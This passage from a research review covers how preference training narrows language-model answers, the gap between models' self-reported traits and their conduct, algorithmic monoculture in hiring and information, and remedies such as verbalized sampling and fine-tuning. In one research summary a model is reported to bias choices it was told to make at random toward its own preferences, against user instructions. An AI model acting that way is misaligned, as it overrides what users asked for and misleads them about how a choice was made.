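Preference training had similar effects. With RLHF on Llama, the default fell on the trained side 52% of the time at a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.2 and 90% at 0.02. At the weakest penalty, this rate was 92% when all the preference labels favoured one side and 93% when a quarter of them favoured the other. The size of the majority hardly mattered because the reward model scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. Even with a split of 55 to 45, the rate reached 70%. When a model always gives the same answer, that answer may therefore come from a small majority among its raters.

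DPO on GPT-4.1 mini provides the best reason to measure the default and steerability separately. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength, but steerability stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty and fell below 25% under the weakest. Two copies trained with different penalties could therefore give the same answers to neutral prompts and still differ greatly in how well a user could steer them.

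### Inability or refusal

A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may be unable to tell which answer belongs to that side, or it may recognize the answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize the other side's answer. Training on recognition alone then restored steerability, while most copies kept their trained default. This suggests that developers can repair steerability without undoing the default. It doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the steering failures, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording and training on one may have carried over to the other.

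The copies may also have lost less knowledge than the recognition scores suggest. A question counts as recognised only if the model picks correctly for both descriptions, so random picks would score 25%. The copies scored 11%, which suggests that they often chose the same answer whichever side the prompt described. They could still argue for the other side in their own words. Their score for such arguments fell only from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 means neutral. So part of the failure was a fixed habit of choosing one option in two-option questions.

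A smaller experiment with political survey questions fits the recognition account less well. After training, steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition still raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided to isolate its effect. Developers train deployed assistants on many objectives at once, so these percentages are not evidence of how steerable a commercial chatbot is. They do show that a model with a fixed default can be easy or hard to steer, and that a user has to test the model to find out which.

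### Setting how often each perspective appears

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective that lets developers choose how often each perspective appears. Let $p(s)$ be the share of answers that express perspective $s$, and $q(s)$ the share that the developer wants. The proposal takes the usual objective $J$, with its penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the reference model, and subtracts a second penalty of strength $\gamma$:

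$$J(\pi) - \gamma \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

If $p_0(s)$ is the share of each perspective at the ordinary optimum, the new optimum is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; q(s)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

In an earlier example, a reward gap of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 turned an even split into 99 to 1. With an even target, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 reduces this to 92 to 8, and a $\gamma$ of 0.9 reduces it to 62 to 38.

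The objective changes only each perspective's share of the answers. Within a perspective, the answers keep the proportions they would have at the ordinary optimum. If ordinary training leaves one stock argument for each side, this method produces those two arguments in the chosen proportions.

In the practical version, a judge model rates the stance of each answer, and training rewards stances that are too rare. In two runs with a small Llama model, divergence from the target fell by 59% and 40%, but answers still narrowed on a separate dimension that the training rewarded. The method pools all the answers on a dimension before comparing them with the target, so a model can meet the target by taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who repeats a single question may still get the same answer every time. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method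 preserves steerability.

### Stable test scores that don't predict conduct

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent scores and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Narrowing can make a test look reliable without making it valid. A model that agrees with every statement gets the same score each time, whatever the statements are about.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that chatbots are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times in separate conversations. The scores were highly consistent, with a reliability of at least 0.93 on all five traits that emerged. People then rated samples of the models' ordinary replies for the same traits.

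The average correlation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings was 0.09. For caution it was −0.14, even though people's ratings differed clearly between models. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, which could be due to chance with only 25 models. The human ratings were somewhat noisy, but consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The models' order by self-rating on agree-or-disagree items was also unrelated to their order on short scenarios about the same habits.

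The order of the answer options can affect a model's answers more than the wording of the question. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, presenting each item separately to avoid effects of question order. When the researchers reworded the items, most models' answers stayed about as consistent as people's. But when they reversed the answer scale, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

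Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, which also made the scores look meaningful. But on both tests, the scores correlated negatively with the models' conduct. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its reference letters for women emphasized warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt applicants. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or race may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't, in which case the test would measure a stock reply.

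Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether questionnaire items give away what they measure. When they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, models answered less consistently. They also compared questionnaire scores with the probabilities that eight open models gave to different replies to real users' queries. Two values questionnaires produced rankings of a model's values that correlated at 0.74, but their correlation with the ranking from the replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire scores did predict which of the same replies they identified with, so the replies have some relation to what the tests measure.

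A model's advice can also contradict its self-ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items into 2,262 dilemmas and asked 25 models to recommend one of two actions. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but on dilemmas that divided people, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In another dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all ten human raters preferred to wait.

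Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, each model gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its runs on average. This figure overstates how one-sided the models' ordinary advice is, because the prompt required them to commit to one action.

### Evidence for real dispositions

*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes the opposite view. It reports that models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a consistent ranking, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. It interprets this as a sign of emerging value systems. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed the consistency in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices they had held back.

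Some of these rankings depend on the format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked a model to compare the value of lives in different countries. A four-point scale with no neutral option produced a ranking of countries, while a five-point scale that included one produced nearly uniform scores. The forced choice may have created the ranking, or it may have revealed a weak preference that the neutral option hid. The neutral answer could itself be a stock reply.

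Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affect a model's work. They told models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since 76.8% of the time they preferred work from prompts that urged the model to try hard. The outcome did matter in extreme cases, as models produced worse work for plainly harmful causes than they did with no sponsor.

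The strongest evidence for real dispositions comes from choices that are supposed to be random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities. In new conversations, they asked the models to settle a group's debate by picking one of two activities at random, ignoring any preference. GPT-5.5 still tended to pick the activities it had rated higher. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. When the model could take random digits from a clock, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. A coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

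Betley and colleagues couldn't fully rule out that the ratings partly reflect what the model was trained to treat as good for users. Either way, the ratings predicted choices the model made against the user's instructions in a different task.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues studied five leading models for *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A forum post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that one model's preferences between tasks correlated at 0.94 across repeated tests, and that simple classifiers could predict them from its internal activity. Such preferences may not be likings in the human sense. A participant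 in another forum discussion, *do llms have desires*, points out that a model's rating of how much it likes a task could be a prediction of how well it will perform.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model's ratings of particular options tend to predict its choices and advice about those options. Its self-ratings on broad traits such as caution predict its conduct poorly, and its rankings of outcomes don't predict its effort on unrelated work. A stable answer about a specific choice therefore deserves some trust, but it isn't a sound basis for inferring the model's general character.

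### A procedure for testing a stable answer

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether a model will give its customers cautious advice about money.

1. Ask the direct question in several wordings, including some in which agreement means the opposite, using new conversations and enough runs to rule out a rare answer.
2. Present any options in both orders, with and without a neutral choice.
3. Ask for the opposite view. Have the model pick out the bolder of two replies, then write the best case for booking now. Read the result to check that it really argues for that side.
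4. Give the model realistic requests that never mention caution, like the one about Iceland, and vary decisive details such as the customer's savings.
5. Have people rate a sample of the advice. On one of Contreras's five traits, ratings by model judges matched the models' self-ratings much better than people's ratings did, so a model judge may confirm a false self-description.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
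|---|---|
| The answer changes with the wording or the order of options | The test format largely determines the answer |
| The answer is stable, but the advice doesn't match it | The answer is a poor guide to conduct and may be a stock reply |
| The answer and the advice match, and the model argues the other side well | The model has a default that users can override |
| The answer and the advice match, and the model can't argue the other side | The model has a default and low steerability on this topic |

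## Decisions when many people receive the same answers

Many answers lose value when they spread. A shop name is less distinctive if a thousand other owners got the same suggestion, and if a model recommends supplier A to every company in an industry, A may run out of stock. Other advice is just as good when everyone gets it, such as when a travel assistant tells customers to check their savings before booking. Mistakes also do more damage when everyone gets the same ones, because nobody can turn to an adviser who would have got it right.

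Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, about 65% of good applicants get at least one rejection, but the probability of getting ten is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same screener and so make the same decisions, all ten employers reject the same 10% of good applicants and accept the other 90%. In both cases, the average good applicant gets one wrongful rejection.

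### How a more accurate tool can lower the total

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers use the same algorithm or very similar ones. The term is an analogy to farming a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

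In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's. The staff rankings have independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate in its ranking.

However accurate the staff rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other does, although the two firms would hire better people in total if neither used it. This holds under two conditions:

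- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in that ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The first condition makes independence valuable because the second firm always gets the second candidate on a shared ranking, but can often hire its first choice if it has its own. Under the second condition, a firm that adopts the algorithm makes things harder for its rival.

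Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm, and the factor is 0.5 for the staff rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm's. The staff then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

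| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whether the other firm uses the algorithm or relies on staff. But when both firms choose it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both relied on staff.

The loss here is less than half a percent, compared with about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff. The conditions also do not always hold. In another standard ranking model, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm has no effect of its own, so each firm should use the most accurate ranking. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

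*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when any number of firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best total they could reach with the sources available. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the sources are biased enough to break the second assumption, the total can fall much further short of the best.

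### Who goes without a job

The example of the ten employers leaves out that employers have posts to fill. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if ten firms share a ranking and each has one post, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Ten people get jobs, just as they would with ten different rankings, so the shared ranking changes only who goes without one. A shared ranking can exclude more people when the number of people chosen isn't fixed. For example, every film award could go to the same actor.

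Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms. If the firms make independent errors in scoring candidates, and very large errors are rare enough, almost all the jobs go to the best candidates, because a strong candidate needs a high score from only one firm. If the firms share an algorithm, every firm rejects some strong candidates, and weaker ones get jobs instead. But anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. The shared algorithm therefore hurts the firms, but applicants on average get employers they like better.

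People's errors aren't independent either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A shared tool can also combine many assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of many independent scores, slightly worse hires when each used its own score, and the worst hires when they all shared a single score.

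Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. If everyone relies on the same ratings, a good option that happens to get poor early ratings may never be tried again. Groups that learn separately each have their own chance to discover it. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to find the better of two options. The advantage shrinks if some people ignore the ratings or if the platform deliberately tests less popular options, as many platforms do.

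### Hiring with shared screeners

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models scored 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none. Using different models prevents much of this exclusion, but far less than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

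The researchers then gave each firm one post to fill, and the results largely matched Peng and Garg's predictions. Among the markets that used language models, firms were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same model, but the applicants they hired got jobs they liked better. Firms did best when each used a recent model. These models made similar errors, but their accuracy outweighed this. Sharing a model also made extra applications less useful. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

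Some groups may also be affected more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) counts an applicant as excluded if at least nine of ten models put the chance of a callback below 50%, and reports that exclusion rates differ between demographic groups.

The best evidence from real hiring predates the use of language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them with algorithms that scored how applicants played online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. On average, 41.8% of a position's applicants got a negative recommendation. If the recommendations had been independent and every position had that average rate, about one person in 6,000 would have got a negative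 recommendation for all ten.

One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance could count against them in many applications. Another may be that some applicants were unsuitable for all ten jobs. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell how much each reason contributed.

They compared the results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every firm matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters designed those applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, so their rejections would be correlated even if every employer used its own staff. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 4% is due to the shared vendor.

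Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52 models, but people apply for only some jobs. In a simulation with more realistic choices of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk that all would be rejected below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### The range of claims people see

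Chatbots can also narrow the information that reaches a population. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the claims in answers from 27 models with those on web pages. They put 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, into 200 prompts. Another model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then calculated the effective number of different claims on each topic as $e^H$, where $H$ is entropy.

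Samples miss rare claims, especially when the source is varied. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated the share of each source's output that its sample represented, and trimmed the models' samples until all represented the same share.

GPT-5, the most varied model, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages, which were up to 40 Google results per topic. GPT-5 was thus about 16% less varied than the search results. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), which announced the study, wrongly gives this shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more varied the search results were than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger than measured, because the search samples were often less complete than the models' samples.

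Variety depended on the size of the model and on its access to sources:

- Medium-sized models had an average of about 910 claims. Small models had about 219 more and large ones about 186 fewer, perhaps because large models memorise more.
- Giving models passages from web pages added about 657 claims to an average of 940. Topics about the United States gained more than those about most other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the US.

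Newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 gained the most. This may be consistent with the evidence that newer models repeat themselves more, since a model can include more facts across 200 different prompts and still answer any one prompt the same way each time.

The study didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the variety may be errors. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so the comparison shows how much a large group could come across between them, but is little guide to what one person learns from a chatbot instead of the first search result. The models' knowledge was also uneven. For five of eight countries, their answers in English covered a wider range of claims from the English Wikipedia than from the Wikipedia in the local language.

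### Effects on writing and ideas

People who use a chatbot can change or reject its suggestions, so their work may vary more than the chatbot's own answers. Early experiments still found some loss of variety. In 2023, Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, and with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), their study was among the first to show that writing with a model makes content more alike. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied.

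Access to one AI idea made the stories slightly more alike, raising their average similarity score by 0.9 points from 90.0 for unaided stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI personas. These stories were slightly less alike than unaided ones, by 0.5 points with one idea and 0.4 with five, though differences this small could be due to chance.

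In another large experiment, AI ideas made people's ideas more varied. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found the largest increases among people who saw many AI ideas. Two ideas from this group differed more than two from the control group in about 65% of comparisons when people knew which ideas came from AI, and 63% when they didn't. Among people who saw few AI ideas, variety rose only slightly or not at all. A model's suggestions may add variety when they differ from one another and from what people would have come up with on their own.

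On average, though, people's creative work is still somewhat more alike when they use AI, according to *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 results from 19 studies. A shorter version of the review, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives the difference as a third of a standard deviation. The difference was larger when the task limited what people could write about than when it was very open, and it may continue after people stop using AI.

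These averages may not apply to a particular workplace. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. The models have also changed. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas from later models came closer to the variety of human ideas than those from an early version of GPT-4. A pool of ideas drawn equally from four companies' models was almost as varied as the human ideas. A group whose members use different models may therefore lose less variety than one whose members all use the same model.

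### When everyone should get the same answer

People also converge on the same answers without language models. Students asked to name a tree often say *oak*, and search engines send many people to the same few pages. The harm from a shared answer should therefore be measured against what people would have done without the model, which may not have been very varied.

Sometimes everyone should get the same answer. When a carbon monoxide alarm sounds, for example, people should go outside and call for help. If ten people ask a model what to do and get ten different instructions, some of them will be in more danger than others. Varied answers would help only if the usual answer were wrong.

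A wrong answer that everyone receives puts them all at risk at once, but it is also easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that hiring discrimination is easier to detect in one shared ranking than in the combined effect of many. This advantage exists only if someone checks the answer and can change it. For safety advice, the best protection is therefore to test the common answer thoroughly, since varying the answers would give some people worse advice.

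The best answer sometimes depends on how many people act on it. Supplier A may be the best choice for any one company but a poor choice if a hundred companies order in the same week. A model answering one company's request can't account for this unless the prompt includes the other companies' likely orders or A's remaining capacity.

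## Widening the answers, and when not to

Widening a model's answers can help someone who wants many good suggestions for a shop's name, or someone simulating a survey who wants answers in the same proportions as the public's. It doesn't help someone looking up the highest safe dose of a medicine, because only one answer is right. If the model's usual answer is wrong, widening helps only someone who can recognise the right one among the alternatives.

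The shop owner can hardly have too much variety as long as the names are good, but for the survey, too much variety is as wrong as too little. The remedies range from changing a setting, which takes almost no effort, to retraining the model.

### Temperature and sampling cutoffs

Raising the temperature can't restore much variety when one answer is nearly certain. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to pick between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It picked the first in all 200 runs. On some tasks of this kind, the log-probability of the leading answer was 14 higher than that of the next, which means odds of about a million to one. Temperature divides this gap, so a 70 to 30 split would need a temperature of

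$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

OpenAI allows a maximum temperature of 2, and even at that setting the second answer would appear only about once in 1,100 runs. Raising the temperature works better when several answers already have a reasonable probability.

High temperatures also make nonsense more likely, so the software often discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. *Min-p* sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the leading token's. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that such cutoffs involve a trade-off between variety and validity, because valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones. If the valid tokens rank first, second and fifth, a cutoff that keeps the fifth also keeps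 two invalid ones. The models also put most of their probability on a few valid tokens, so a strict cutoff leaves little variety.

### Verbalized sampling

In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with a stated probability. The standard prompt from Zhang and colleagues is for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution. Another version is for responses that each have a probability below 10%, and lowering this limit makes the answers more varied.

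The method can produce more varied answers by changing the request, but it doesn't undo the narrowing. A post-trained model still gives a typical reply to each request. A model that tells its usual joke when asked for one will give a set of different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities, because five identical jokes would be a very untypical reply.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time, measured by embedding distance. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

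| | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. As with batches of random numbers, a list with or without probabilities may overstate the variety that separate users would see.

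A judge model rated the quality of the writing. For poems, average quality was similar to that from ordinary prompting, but it fell in smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini. Larger models lost less, and their quality improved when they reasoned first or gave their answers over several turns. Asking for too many answers in one reply also lowered quality. On questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", the models covered more of the possible answers, and almost all they gave were still correct.

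In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues used the method to write 1,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. These models averaged 36.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.3% when the problems came from plain lists, 30.6% when they came from separate requests, and 32.8% without fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the extra variety was useful, since it doesn't depend on embeddings or on a judge's taste.

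### What the stated probabilities mean

A probability beside an answer could describe how often the answer appears in text, how many people would give it, or how likely it is to be true. These can differ greatly, since many people would answer with a popular misconception even though it is false.

The probabilities a model states seem to reflect frequency in text fairly well, at least for simple lists. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched each state's frequency in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12).

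A model's direct estimate of the whole distribution of answers can also be a useful estimate of what people would answer. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 opinion questions with real survey results, using the *total variation distance*, which is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The distance was 0.22 when the model estimated the distribution directly and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents. Even on the 25 questions where the direct estimates were least accurate, they were closer than the simulated respondents, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency on nine tasks about human behaviour, with some exceptions.

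Jang and colleagues also found that models could describe artificial distributions almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence, because the prompts gave the target proportions and the models only had to repeat them.

Stated probabilities are less dependable as measures of truth. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that probabilities estimated from repeated answers were a better guide than stated ones for GPT-4.1 mini, but a worse one for GPT-5.4 nano. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several guesses with probabilities made the stated confidence more accurate. These numbers are best tested on questions with known answers before anyone relies on them.

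### Can rewording the prompt be enough?

Jiang and colleagues found that answers remained very similar under min-p sampling, and concluded that a lasting remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out other remedies. They also point out that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety.

They then tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" on 12 topics and 15 models, having chosen the rewordings in advance. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of the metaphor most models would produce, then choose a different approach. Variety increased in about 80% to 92% of the comparisons across topics and embedding measures, depending on the rewording.

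The content changed less clearly. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may contain new ideas, and others may be obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't establish whether the quality of the answers changed.

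Karouzos and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to that of Jiang and colleagues, that changes at inference time alone can't reverse the collapse. The change they tested was turning off visible reasoning. They didn't try asking for several answers or rewording the request, so their result doesn't rule out a gain from prompting.

Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 continue poems. The base model had a variety score of 45.4%. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, so the change in prompting recovered a little over half of the lost variety. Some of the base model's variety may have been incoherence, however.

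For multiple-choice questions, users can also vary the prompt between runs. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona. This reduced the distance from the real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36 without any extra requests. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Part of the gain could be noise, because any added spread would bring such concentrated answers closer to a real survey. But the correlation between the simulated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans also rose, from 0.57 to 0.68.

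### Why banning the usual answer may promote the next one

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time, a second 15% of the time, and five others 1% each. If a ban removes the first answer and the rest keep their relative proportions, the second answer's share becomes

$$\frac{0.15}{1 - 0.80} = 75\%$$

The ban has replaced one dominant answer with another. Jang and colleagues saw something similar when they asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78% of runs, and when they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%. The shared second choices in the One-Word Census suggest that different models may also give the same replacement.

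Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured this displacement in 44,782 stories by 20 models. They calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, then divided it between newly common names and the model's old favourites, meaning names given to at least 2% of its characters before any remedy. One remedy was to ban each model's 20 most common names.

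| | Chance of a shared name | From old favourites | From other names | Real names in English stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Top 20 names banned | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Running count of names | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban reduced repetition by more than three quarters overall, so new favourites only partly replaced the old ones. *Hemlock* became a favourite in Gemma's stories, and many of the replacements weren't real names. But in Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom named its characters without a ban, the chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%, and the model used *Zorvath* 78 times. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce repetition.

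In the remedy in the last row, the model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. A program checks how common each name was in the model's earlier stories and in the current batch. It picks the most probable set in which every name has a frequency below 2%, or the least repetitive set if none qualifies. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

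Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and verbalized sampling, which reduced repetition by 89% without the count. The count is still needed because separate requests otherwise carry no information about one another. One Qwen model without it named about a tenth of its characters *Elara* throughout a run of 209 stories, but the name soon became rare when the count was used. The method controls only names, so the plots can stay as similar as before.

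### Fine-tuning on varied human answers

Training can change what a model does by default, but it needs suitable data and access to the model's weights. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning is enough if the examples come from the population that the model should imitate. They compared the chance that two model answers match with the chance that two human answers match:

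$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's share of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the human share. A ratio of 2 means the model's effective number of answers is half the human number. A ratio below 1 means the model is *over-dispersed*, or more varied than the people it should imitate.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a median ratio close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

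Smaller datasets could make the problem worse. The model that started close to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. One reason is that a model fitted to few examples overshoots in one direction or the other. If people split evenly between two answers, half the fitted models might learn a 70 to 30 split and the other half a 30 to 70 split. These errors cancel when averaged across models, but two answers from any one model match 58% of the time instead of 50%.

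With enough data, the ratio has to approach 1, because the training objective also limits the error in variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\sum_i q_i^2 - \sum_i p_i^2\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the divergence on the right. Once it is down to 0.01, the two matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

Their programming experiment compared the structure of programs written by the same four models with that of correct programs written by people. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models were too narrow and the two Qwen models too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios closer to 1. The comparison included any model-written program that Python could parse, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from programs that didn't solve the problem.

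A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the model gives each answer as often as people do. If people split 80 to 20 and the model splits 20 to 80, the ratio is exactly 1, so researchers also need to compare the share of each answer.

### Rewarding variety during reinforcement learning

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently under different role numbers. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with instructions that number its role from 1 to 6. Each answer earns a reward for quality and another for its distance from the nearest of the other five,

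$$d_i = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

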